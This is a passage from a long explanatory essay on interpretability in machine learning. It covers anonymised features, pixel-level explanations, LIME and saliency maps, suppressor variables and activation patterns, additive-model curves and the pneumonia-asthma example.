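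The developers of that tree could at least look up which features each component combines. With a linear model, they could also rewrite the formula in terms of the original features, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure. A tree doesn't simplify this way, because a threshold on a component is a threshold on a weighted sum of many features.

Even that option isn't available with a widely used public dataset on credit card fraud, which describes about 285,000 card payments by European cardholders. To protect confidentiality, its publishers replaced the original features with 28 principal components, named V1 to V28. Only the time and amount of each payment kept their meaning. A model trained on these data might flag a payment because V14, a real example of a feature like the taxonomy's x12, is below −5. That rule could be accurate and easy to apply, but a customer couldn't contest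 it and a bank employee couldn't check it against the facts.

The publishers had good reason to do this. Two papers in Zytek and colleagues' review also found that uninterpretable features may be preferable when privacy is important.

### Retraining and recent user studies

A developer who still has the original features can fix this by training the model on interpretable ones. Zewe quotes Zytek as saying that her team trained the child welfare model using only features that met the team's definitions, and that the drop in performance was "almost negligible". Neither *Sibyl* nor the taxonomy paper gives the accuracy before and after, or the number of features that remained, so readers can't check how small the drop was.

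Zytek is more cautious in her doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025). She writes that interpretable features sometimes reduce performance significantly, and that regulations or a lack of resources can rule out retraining. In MIT's lecture, a model using automatically engineered features of Californian housing and a model using the basic features each explained roughly 85% of the variation in prices. That is a single dataset, and the general question of accuracy needs much more evidence.

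In the thesis, Zytek also tested whether people benefit when an explanation uses interpretable features. The 94 participants saw explanations of predictions about house prices and students' grades, with one subject in the model's own features and the other in translated ones. Participants without expertise in data or real estate rated about 40% of the translated explanations as very or extremely useful, compared with about 20% of the untranslated ones. One asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" could mean. People who worked with data gained less from the translation, probably because Zytek had designed it for laypeople.

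In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) took users' understanding into account when selecting features. About 30 people rated each feature in two datasets, one on telecom customers and one on the physical signs of smoking, using a questionnaire from *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). Some ratings were unexpected. For example, "Hearing (right)" scored fairly low despite its plain wording, possibly because people didn't know the units.

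For each dataset, Rossberg and colleagues then trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five best-understood features among the eight or nine most informative. *Improving Explanations* (2026) had tried this kind of joint selection but had not tested the explanations on users. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced serum creatinine and a liver enzyme. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for smokers and non-smokers, was 75.5% with the better-understood features and 75.4% with the most informative ones. A model with all 24 features reached 83.1%, so limiting the explanation to five features seems to have lowered accuracy far more than choosing understandable ones did.

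The user results were mixed. When 60 participants compared two explanations of the same prediction, they preferred the one with better-understood features in 200 of 300 choices for the smoking data and 185 of 300 for the telecom data. But when 59 others rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were 0.08 and 1.03 points, neither statistically significant. The two sets of features overlapped, which may have made the explanations too similar for their ratings to differ much. Both tests also relied on what people said they understood. None of the participants had to use an explanation to predict what the model would do or spot its mistakes.

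## Why a single pixel value explains little

Researchers disagree about whether a raw input such as a pixel is interpretable. Lipton sees an advantage for deep neural networks in that they usually work on raw or lightly processed data, which he calls "intuitively meaningful", whereas linear models often need heavily engineered features to be as accurate. Others hold that a pixel value often can't be interpreted by itself. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020), for instance, gives the "poor interpretability" of pixels as a reason to explain image classifiers in terms of larger regions.

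The two sides are answering different questions. One is what the input measures. For an MNIST pixel that is easy, since it measures darkness at one position. The other is what the value implies for the answer. Someone who learns that the pixel in row 15, column 9 has a value of 230 can conclude almost nothing about which digit it belongs to. (With the anonymous column V14 in the credit card data, outsiders can't answer either question.)

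Pixels pass Lipton's test for inputs if an "intuitive explanation" only has to describe the measurement, but not if it has to help a person follow the model's reasoning.

### Shifts, shared values and the number of possible images

A single pixel value explains little partly because it can change when the digit doesn't. If a 1 drawn as a plain vertical bar, 20 pixels high and two wide, moves one pixel to the right, the 20 pixels along its old left edge switch from ink to background, and 20 on the other side switch from background to ink. These 40 values change by the largest possible amount, but the bar's height, width and number of loops stay the same. A blank image also differs from the original at 40 pixels, so for a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares images pixel by pixel, the shifted 1 is exactly as far from the original as the blank image is. MNIST's centring removes most such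 shifts, but Yadav and Bottou's rounding error showed that models trained on the dataset are sensitive even to half a pixel.

A single pixel value also explains little because the same value turns up in nearly every class. Ink in the middle of the grid is common in a 1, a 3 and an 8, so it counts against a 0 but does little to decide between the other digits. Most of the evidence lies in combinations of pixels, and in some tasks all of it does. Suppose an image has only four pixels, 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and exactly two are dark. The task is to tell horizontal lines (1 and 2, or 3 and 4) from diagonal ones (1 and 4, or 2 and 3). Each pixel is dark in one of the two horizontal images and one of the two diagonal images, so its value alone is no evidence either way. But the two top pixels together are enough, because they match only when the line is horizontal.

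A linear classifier can't learn this rule. If each dark pixel counts as 1, the scores of the two horizontal images add up to

(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₀) + (θ₃ + θ₄ + θ₀)

and those of the two diagonal images to

(θ₁ + θ₄ + θ₀) + (θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₀)

The horizontal images and the diagonal images have the same total score whatever the weights are. If both horizontal images score above zero, at least one diagonal image must too, and the model misclassifies it. A decision tree can solve the task by checking pixel 1 and then pixel 2, but the value of pixel 1 doesn't help identify the class until pixel 2 is also known.

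A decision tree that uses only three single-pixel tests can classify about half of MNIST correctly, whereas guessing would get about a tenth right. Individual pixels therefore carry information, but not in a form that a person would accept as a reason. A model may also rely on combinations of pixels that no person would notice. Lipton mentions experiments in which convolutional networks misclassified images that researchers had altered imperceptibly.

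There are far too many combinations of pixel values to explain one at a time. With 256 possible values for each of 784 pixels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with about 1,900 digits. Restricting every pixel to black or white still leaves about 10²³⁶. Even a patch of 5 by 5 black-or-white pixels, the size that LeNet-5's first layer takes in, has 33,554,432 possible patterns, whereas MNIST has 70,000 images in total. A doctor's form with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, few enough for a person to list. An explanation of an image classifier has to sort images into a few kinds, such as "the ink encloses a white area", and such a description is already a feature computed from many pixels.

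### Shuffling the pixels

Shuffling the 784 pixel positions in the same random way for every training and test image would change the pixels' arrangement but keep their values. Each digit would become a scatter of grey dots. No information would be lost, because anyone who knew how the positions were shuffled could restore the images, but a person couldn't read the shuffled digits.

Several kinds of model would learn equally well from images whose pixels had all been rearranged in the same way. If pixel 400 moves to position 17, a linear model's best weight for it moves there too, and the total is unchanged because the order of addition doesn't matter. In a decision tree, a test on pixel 400 becomes a test on pixel 17. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first hidden layer receives all 784 pixel values, so its weights can be rearranged in the same way. Training normally starts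 from random weights that don't depend on position, so the original order gives no advantage.

A convolutional network is different because its first layer works on small patches. In the original image, a patch of 25 pixels might contain part of a stroke. After the shuffle, the 25 values in a patch come from all over the image, so there are no stroke ends for a detector to find.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the experiment on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). He trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on each dataset, with the pixels in their original order and then in one fixed shuffled order. The table gives each network's best test accuracy.

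| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels barely changed the fully connected network's accuracy, but the convolutional network lost its advantage and ended up slightly behind. Its error rate on MNIST more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%, and its accuracy on the photographs fell by over 30 percentage points. Ivan explains that the shuffle destroys local patterns that recur within an image, such as edges, but preserves the similarities within a class and the differences between classes. The convolutional network's mistakes on the photographs support this, since it confused many of the same classes before and after the shuffle, especially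 cats and dogs. In another test, he cut the photographs into 16 square blocks and shuffled only the blocks, which also lowered accuracy considerably.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern on MNIST with other networks. A fully connected network had an error rate of about 3% with or without the shuffle. For ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, the error rate went from between 1.4% and 2.5% to between 4.1% and 6.0%, depending on the training settings. They also shuffled the training images and the test images independently of each other. Error rates then rose to 49–50% for the fully connected network and 44–46% for ResNet-50, which they describe as close to guessing. (That description only fits a task with two classes. Someone guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time.)

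The fully connected network thus depends on each position keeping the same role from one image to the next, but not on neighbouring pixels staying neighbours. People rely mainly on how the pixels are arranged. They can read a 7 in white on black, in faded ink, at twice the size or in another corner of the page, although each of these changes many pixel values. An explanation that consists of pixel values leaves out the arrangement a person would use to check it, which is also why researchers often display a linear classifier's 784 weights as a picture.

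### A pruned network and the centring of the digits

Pixels might still become easier to interpret if the model has few enough connections to follow. A group of researchers tried this with a small MNIST network that had two hidden layers of 32 units each, 26,432 weights (not counting biases) and an accuracy of over 95%. They pruned it by removing most of its weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and training the network again. With only 539 weights left, about 2% of the original number, it still classified 90.5% of the test images correctly.

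The researchers then drew the whole computation as a graph, with a node for each quantity and a line wherever one quantity fed into another. The graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 lines, and they found it hard to gain any insight from it. Most of it consisted of single pixels and their connections to the first hidden layer. They replaced that part with one picture for each first-layer unit, showing the unit's weights at the positions of the corresponding pixels. Some pictures had recognisable shapes, while others looked like random dots.

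The researchers pruned only the later layers, since pictures of the first layer's weights don't get harder to take in as more of their pixels are filled. This network kept about 95% of its original weights, reached an accuracy of 93.5% and was easier to follow than the one with 539 weights. Its later layers fitted into one clear diagram per digit. For example, a reader could see that the network rejected 0 for an image of a 1 because one unit responded to ink in the middle. The score for the digit 2 was always −2.39, so the network predicted a 2 only when every other score was lower.

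The method that produced this gain also made it less clear what some of the first-layer units detected. It worked badly on a convolutional network, where each weight is used at many positions. Even after heavy pruning, which reduced that network's accuracy to 80%, the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 nodes. But the experiment is good evidence that the number of weights is a poor measure of how easy a model is to understand, because tens of thousands of weights arranged as pictures were easier to read than a few hundred listed one by one.

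A reader who studied the pictures noticed that most units seemed to rule digits out. Some responded to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a 0 usually has none. Two units that counted against a 1 reacted strongly to the bottom tip of a 7. This seems odd at first, because a 1 also has a bottom tip.

The reader attributed this to MNIST's centring of digits by their ink, which moves a top-heavy 7 down the grid and brings its lower tip close to the bottom edge. The ink of a 1 is spread evenly from top to bottom, so its ends stay further from the edges. Ink near the bottom edge is therefore evidence against a 1, but only in images centred this way. Similarly, a unit that counted against a 3 responded to the tail of a 2 on the far right. A 3 has most of its ink on the right, so centring moves it left and leaves that area empty.

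If this is correct, the network could do well without distinguishing straight lines from curves or checking whether strokes join. It could rely on how far the ink extends from the centre in each direction. This explanation fits what Yadav and Bottou found about half-pixel shifts, but it rests on inspection of the pictures. A direct test would be to centre the digits by their bounding boxes, retrain the network and see whether these units disappear. The explanation also suggests that a person may need to know how the dataset was prepared before a pixel's value makes sense. The rule "dark near the bottom edge, so not a 1" is well justified, but by a step in that preparation which nobody could work out from the pixel.

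### Why columns in a table are different

Shuffling the columns of a patient table, by contrast, doesn't make it harder for a doctor to understand, as long as each column keeps its heading, because "age: 70" means the same in the third column as in the ninth. The heading provides the context that a pixel gets from its neighbours.

A column also refers to the same property in every row, whereas pixel 400 may fall on a loop in one image, on the end of a stroke in the next and on empty background in a third. A systolic blood pressure of 190 is a cause for concern in almost any patient, so a doctor can form an opinion about it before seeing the rest of the record. That opinion may change once the doctor sees the rest, but it gives the doctor something to compare with the model's behaviour, as the child welfare screener had with the missing dates of birth. No such comparison is possible for a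 single pixel, because nobody has a prior opinion about whether darkness in row 15, column 9 should favour a 7.

Using fewer inputs often makes a model easier to interpret when the data is a table, but not when it is an image. A risk score based on five columns is easier to discuss than one based on fifty. A digit classifier that used only five pixels would also have fewer parts, but each pixel would still mean little without the pixels around it.

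### Grouping pixels into regions

The usual remedy is to group pixels into regions and use those to explain the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour or brightness. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the default algorithm is quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position. LIME then describes the image by a list with one entry per superpixel, 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) calls this list the interpretable representation and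 notes that LIME builds its explanation on the list, not on the image itself. With 50 superpixels there are about 10¹⁵ possible lists, far fewer than the number of possible images.

Next, LIME makes many copies of the image with randomly chosen regions hidden, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a linear model to the results:

predicted score = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

Each z is the 1 or 0 for a region, and each β is that region's importance. Copies with fewer hidden regions get more weight in the fit, because the aim is to describe the classifier's behaviour near the original image.

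Suppose an image of a 7 has just two regions, the top bar and the stem. (The numbers here are invented.) The classifier gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 when both are visible, 0.30 with only the bar, 0.40 with only the stem and 0.05 with neither. If all four copies count equally, the bar's importance is the average probability with the bar minus the average without it:

(0.95 + 0.30)/2 − (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.40

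The same calculation gives the stem an importance of 0.50. These scores describe parts of a 7 that a person can point to, which is an improvement on 784 separate values. LIME then spreads each region's importance over all of its pixels, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes, and displays the result as a coloured map.

How the software hides a region also affects what the map can show. By default, LIME fills a hidden region with its average colour. This works for a patch of fur in a photograph, but the middle of a 0 is plain white, so filling it this way changes nothing. LIME will therefore rate the middle as unimportant, even though its emptiness is what distinguishes a 0 from an 8. Filling regions with grey or black avoids this problem but produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Explaining image classifiers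 by removing input features using generative models* proposes filling the gap with plausible content from an image-generating model instead.

### Why a map of important pixels isn't yet a reason

Even a perfect map would show only where the evidence is. If a classifier calls an image a 9 and the map highlights the loop at the top, the classifier may depend on the loop's closure, roundness, size or height above the centre. The map would look the same in each case. To find out which property matters, a researcher would have to test named features rather than pixels or regions, varying one at a time. For instance, the researcher could test closure by opening a small gap in the loop, which turns the figure into something like a 4.

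Saliency maps have the same problem. They show how strongly each pixel affects the score, so they need no regions. For a convolutional network, the map for one image of a 3 may trace the rough curves of the digit, but the map for another 3 is different.

A reasonable-looking saliency map is weak evidence of how a classifier works. Researchers found that several kinds of saliency map looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. They therefore proposed two checks, replacing the trained network's weights with random ones and training the network on randomly assigned labels. A map that stays much the same after either change can't be showing what the network learned. The basic saliency map changed as it should, but maps from some more elaborate methods, including a popular one called guided backpropagation, did not.

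The choice of regions also matters a good deal. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. They explained its predictions with LIME several times, changing only the method of dividing the page. Two methods, quickshift and a common alternative called SLIC, produced ordinary superpixels. Another used boxes around text located by text-recognition software, and another used a grid of four by four rectangles.

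Because LIME hides regions at random, two runs on the same page can rank the regions differently. Telnoff and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for the text boxes and 0.98 for the grid. The grid scored highest even though it ignores the content of the page, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the regions are meaningful. The researchers point out that agreement depends heavily on the number of regions, since LIME needs fewer samples to estimate fewer importances.

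They also measured how well LIME's linear model matched the classifier near each image. Even with text boxes, the linear model accounted for only about 56% of the variation in the classifier's output, compared with 39% for quickshift superpixels and 22% for SLIC superpixels. A map that looks definite may therefore come from a rather poor approximation.

The most practical result concerned a known flaw in the dataset. Many documents carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. When LIME used text boxes as regions, it ranked the code as the most important region on 15 pages. When it used SLIC segments, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst would almost certainly have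 missed it. The researchers think SLIC tends to merge the code with the background because the code is so small.

Sixty pages is a small sample, and the researchers had no independent proof that the classifier used the code on each of the 15. They also acknowledge that their quality measures don't assess whether the regions are meaningful to a human reader. Still, the text boxes helped because each one encloses something a person can read and name. When the map highlighted a box, an analyst could recognise an identification code and know that it was a bad reason for calling the page an invoice. By contrast, a superpixel in a handwritten digit may cover half a stroke or the whole digit, since all of the ink is about equally dark.

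## What a model's weights say and when they mislead

Decomposability requires an explanation for each parameter as well as each input. For a linear model, the usual explanation is that a weight is the change in the score when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The algebra takes one line:

(θ₁(x₁ + 1) + θ₂x₂ + θ₀) − (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₀) = θ₁

This is true of every linear model, but it describes only the formula, and people usually want to learn about patients or digits. Lipton's suggestion that weights could represent strengths of association between features and the label is a claim about the data, and it can be false even when the model predicts very well.

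The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. If each year of age adds 0.02 to a score, the weight must be 0.2 to give the same predictions if age is recorded in decades. Standardising the features puts their weights on a common scale, but "one unit" then means one standard deviation, which few people can picture.

### One vaccine, two opposite weights

Lipton warns that weights can be fragile because they depend on which other features the model has. In his example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for being old, very young or immunodeficient. He gives no figures, so the example below uses invented ones for 1,000 old people, 80% of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 20% vaccinated.

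| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups, yet vaccinated people have more flu overall, because most of them are old. To turn this into weights, let the score be the base-2 logarithm of the risk in percent, so that adding 1 to the score doubles the risk. A model that knows only whether someone is vaccinated will learn this:

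score = 2.85 + 0.22 × vaccinated

A model that also knows the person's age group will learn this:

score = 2 + 2.32 × old − 1 × vaccinated

The second formula reproduces all four risks in the first two rows. An old vaccinated person scores 3.32, which corresponds to a risk of 10%.

Neither model contains a mistake. Someone who knows only that a person is vaccinated should expect a slightly higher risk of flu, as the first model predicts. But that model's positive weight would badly mislead a person deciding whether to get vaccinated. The phrase "the other features stay the same" covers only the features in the model, and the first model omits age, so age can still vary.

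Adding age doesn't guarantee that the new weight measures the vaccine's effect. If people with weak immune systems are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, adding immunodeficiency would change the weight again. We can't tell from the data whether the list of features is complete, because a relevant cause may not have been recorded. Both features in the second model are easy to understand, but interpretable features aren't enough to determine what a weight means.

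### Weights on features that carry no information

Age and vaccination were both related to flu, but a feature can also get a large weight when it has no connection with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed how this happens in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were concerned about classifiers trained on brain recordings. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

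Suppose a researcher wants to recover a brain signal s from two sensors. The first sensor picks up the signal plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The heartbeat is unrelated to the signal, so the second sensor is useless by itself. The first is also unreliable if the heartbeat is strong. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5 it reads 6, but with no signal and a disturbance of 7 it reads 7. Subtracting the second sensor's reading gives 1 and 0, which are the correct values. To see why the weight must be −1, give the second sensor any weight w:

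x₁ + w × x₂ = s + (1 + w) × d

The disturbance disappears only if w is −1, so the best predictor is x₁ − x₂. Both sensors have weights of the same size, although the second is uncorrelated with the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

Misleading weights can also be positive. Haufe and colleagues constructed another case in which the best linear classifier gives the uninformative feature a positive weight, twice as large as the informative feature's. In a sample of these data, the informative feature correlated at 0.83 with the class label and the uninformative one at 0.04. The classifier's weighted sum of the two correlated at 0.92, so the large weight improved the predictions.

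Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a paper they revised in April 2026, describe a medical case. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that normal pressure is 90 plus half the patient's age, and that only the excess over this baseline matters. The ideal model would then be:

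score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 90

The disease is equally common at every age, yet age has a negative weight. The literal reading of the weight, that an older person has a lower risk at the same blood pressure, is still correct, because a pressure of 140 is 30 above the baseline for a 40-year-old and only 10 above it for an 80-year-old. But the weight doesn't show whether age matters by itself or only corrects the blood pressure for this baseline, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that growing older protects people.

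This ambiguity also affects checks for discrimination. A hiring model with a weight on sex may use sex as evidence of how well someone will work, or it may use sex to correct another feature for a difference between men and women that has no bearing on their work. As Haufe and colleagues point out, an auditor can't distinguish these cases from the weight alone.

### From weights to activation patterns

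Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in their neuroimaging paper. A weight describes how to calculate the model's output from the features. An activation pattern describes the reverse, how strongly the output is reflected in each feature. If ŝ is the output, the pattern's entry for feature j is:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. For models with several outputs, the formula becomes A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where W contains the weights, Σₓ the covariances among the features and Σ_ŝ the covariances among the outputs.

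In the example with two sensors, let the signal have a variance of 1 and the heartbeat a variance of 4. The first sensor's variance is then 5, the second's is 4, and their covariance is also 4. The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is:

a₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The second sensor's entry is zero, as it should be if the aim is to locate the signal. Apart from differences in the features' scales, weights and patterns agree only when the features are uncorrelated. According to Haufe and colleagues, real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

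They also tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 sensors in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained three versions of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. All three gave large weights to the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true signal map was 0.44 for the plain version, 0.65 for a version that set many weights to zero, and 0.76 for one that kept all weights small. For the activation patterns, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99.

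The result for the version with many zero weights matters because people often recommend such models as easier to interpret. A shorter list of weights is quicker to read, but it can easily include a suppressor.

Researchers disagree about how often the problem is serious. One group found, using partly simulated recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, that uninformative features were unlikely to get high weights in most cases. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, by contrast, applies the remedy to models that predict people's test scores from the connections between brain regions. Its example of a suppressor is head movement in the scanner, which could distort one connection and show up clearly in another.

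However, an activation pattern doesn't replace the weight. If the second sensor broke, the predictions would become much worse, and someone who had seen only the pattern wouldn't know that the model relied on that sensor. A proper explanation of the parameter is that its weight is −1 because the sensor measures the heartbeat, which the model subtracts. This is intuitive in Lipton's sense, but it requires knowing how the data were produced.

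### Explanation methods with the same problem

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, asked whether popular explanation methods avoid the mistake. They analysed two features with correlated noise, of which only the first is related to the class. For the best possible classifier, the ratio of the weights is:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

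Here c is the correlation between the two features' noise, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The second feature, which is uninformative, gets a weight of zero only if c is zero. If c is 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, its weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's.

Both LIME and the usual form of SHAP assigned importance to the suppressor. For SHAP, this follows from the formula used for the child welfare model, which multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a feature with a nonzero weight usually has a nonzero contribution. A common test of explanations, which removes a feature and measures how much the predictions worsen, also rated the suppressor as important. The methods that assigned it no importance, including activation patterns, all accounted for correlations in the data.

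Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This is reasonable when searching for the cause of a disease, but too strict when features work only in combination. In the four-pixel task of telling horizontal from diagonal lines, for example, no pixel would count as important, although together they determine the answer. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear case and that interacting features need a clearer definition.

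*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method designed to handle such combinations. PatternLocal first approximates the model near one example with a linear formula, as LIME does. It then calculates how each feature varies with that formula's output across the training data, weighting nearby examples more heavily. In a test with two features that mattered only jointly and one suppressor, LIME and two other methods gave the suppressor substantial importance. PatternLocal gave it almost none, while still assigning importance to the other two features.

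The method also did better than its competitors on synthetic images designed to contain suppressors. But it needs the training data and enough examples similar to the one being explained, so a customer with only a bank's formula and their own records couldn't use it.

### Pictures of a digit classifier's weights

The linear digit classifier from the 1998 comparison has 784 weights for each digit, one per pixel. Arranged in a 28-by-28 grid and coloured by sign and size, they form a picture that people often call a template. One such picture for the digit 0 has a rough ring of positive weights around a distinct spot in the middle. The picture for 3 shows the curves of a 3.

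An image scores highly for 0 when its ink falls on the positive weights and avoids the negative ones. The template of weights explains the whole sum quite well, but a single strong positive weight does not by itself show that ink in that position indicates a 0.

The classifier predicts the digit with the highest of ten totals. Adding 5 to the weight of pixel 400 in all ten templates would raise every total by five times that pixel's value, without changing the predictions. The template for 0 could even have a positive weight in the middle, provided the other templates had larger ones there. Only the differences between templates affect the prediction, so a person who wants to know why the model predicted 0 rather than 8 should look at the template for 0 minus the template for 8.

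Some weights have no effect on a model's predictions for its training data. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, its value is always zero, so ordinary training leaves its weight where it started. If the starting weights are random, that corner will look random when the weights are plotted as an image.

Correlated pixels can also produce suppressors. Suppose one pixel is usually dark in a 0, but is also dark in other digits when the writer used a thick pen. A second pixel is dark only when the pen is thick. A classifier could improve its predictions by subtracting the second pixel from the first. The second pixel would then have a strong negative weight in the template for 0, even if ink there were as common in a 0 as in any other digit.

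The evidence that this happens in images comes from artificial ones. *EXACT (2024)* describes a benchmark in which each image contains a simple shape, such as a T or an L, on a background of noise. Smoothing the noise correlates pixels outside the shape with pixels inside it. Explanation methods then tend to highlight some of the outside pixels, which contain no information about the shape. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated in MNIST, because its creators smoothed the digits and the strokes are several pixels wide. This correlation doesn't establish how many of a template's strong weights are suppressors. To investigate that, one could draw a second picture that shows each pixel's covariance with the difference between two digits' scores. A pixel that is prominent in the difference between the two digits' templates but faint in the second picture probably corrects for other pixels.

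A weight is usually read as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. This reading is also of little help for an image, because darkening one pixel while the other 783 stay the same adds a speck that no one would deliberately make when writing. The reading makes more sense for medical data, where a doctor can at least imagine two patients with the same blood pressure and different ages.

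### Curves in place of weights

When age has a single weight, going from 30 to 40 changes the score as much as going from 80 to 90. Generalized additive models remove this restriction by using a curve for each feature instead. To read one for a patient, a person finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of each plot and adds up the heights of the curves at those values.

A hypothetical model of the risk of death produces a total in log-odds, which the function 1/(1 + e^−total) converts to a probability. The starting constant is −2.5, an age of 75 adds 0.8, and a heart rate of 130 adds 0.6. The total is −1.1, which means a risk of about 25%. If another feature lowered the total by 0.3, the risk would be about 20%.

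The height of a curve means nothing by itself. Raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering the whole heart-rate curve by 1 would leave every patient's prediction unchanged. Readers can instead compare points along a curve, such as how much higher the age curve is at 80 than at 50. Software usually centres each curve around zero to avoid confusion.

The basic form can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. To allow for this, some models include terms for pairs:

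g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs, so a model meant for people to read can include only a few of these pairs.

The curves in a generalized additive model are more flexible than weights, but suppressors can make them misleading in the same way. In the blood-pressure example, the curve for age would fall, and a doctor could misread it as easily as the negative weight. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and extends activation patterns to these models with a method called PatternGAM. The mistake may be more tempting with curves because the plots look like direct evidence of how each feature relates to the outcome.

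### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of why it helps to read a model's curves is the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues (2015), which was intended to help decide which patients to admit first. Its plots showed several effects that made no medical sense. The most striking was that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had treated asthma patients so aggressively.

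Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary treatment but only 5% with aggressive treatment, and that 10% of other patients die. If hospitals treat all their asthma patients aggressively, their records show only the 5% and 10% death rates. A model that predicts deaths accurately from those records has to rate asthma patients as lower risk, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would confirm its predictions.

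Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, so asthma is not a suppressor, and an activation pattern would show the association too. But the association does not measure how urgently a patient needs care. Lipton adds that using the model to set treatment priorities would make its predictions false, because patients with asthma would receive less aggressive treatment and their death rate would rise.

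The additive form also makes the problem fairly easy to fix. Someone can delete the asthma term without changing any other curve, so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. Choosing the correct value is harder because the records contain few asthma patients who got ordinary treatment, so the value has to come from doctors or other data. Retraining the model without the asthma column might not work, since related features could take over part of its effect.

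A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing, which is a strong argument for models with readable parts. But the researchers spotted the asthma effect because it contradicted basic medical knowledge. If the records had exaggerated the risk of a dangerous condition, the curve would have looked plausible and they could have missed the error.

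### Whether seeing the weights helps people

The pneumonia researchers examined their model at length before any hospital relied on it, but most users see a model's output one case at a time and must decide quickly whether to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this situation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a large preregistered study for which they committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw a transparent model with its weights, and others saw only the predictions of a black box.

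On typical apartments, people followed a transparent model with few features about as closely as a black box with many. With either model, they would have done better to accept the prediction than to adjust it. More surprisingly, when the model was badly wrong, people who could see how it worked were worse at correcting its errors than people who couldn't. The researchers thought the additional information had overwhelmed these participants.

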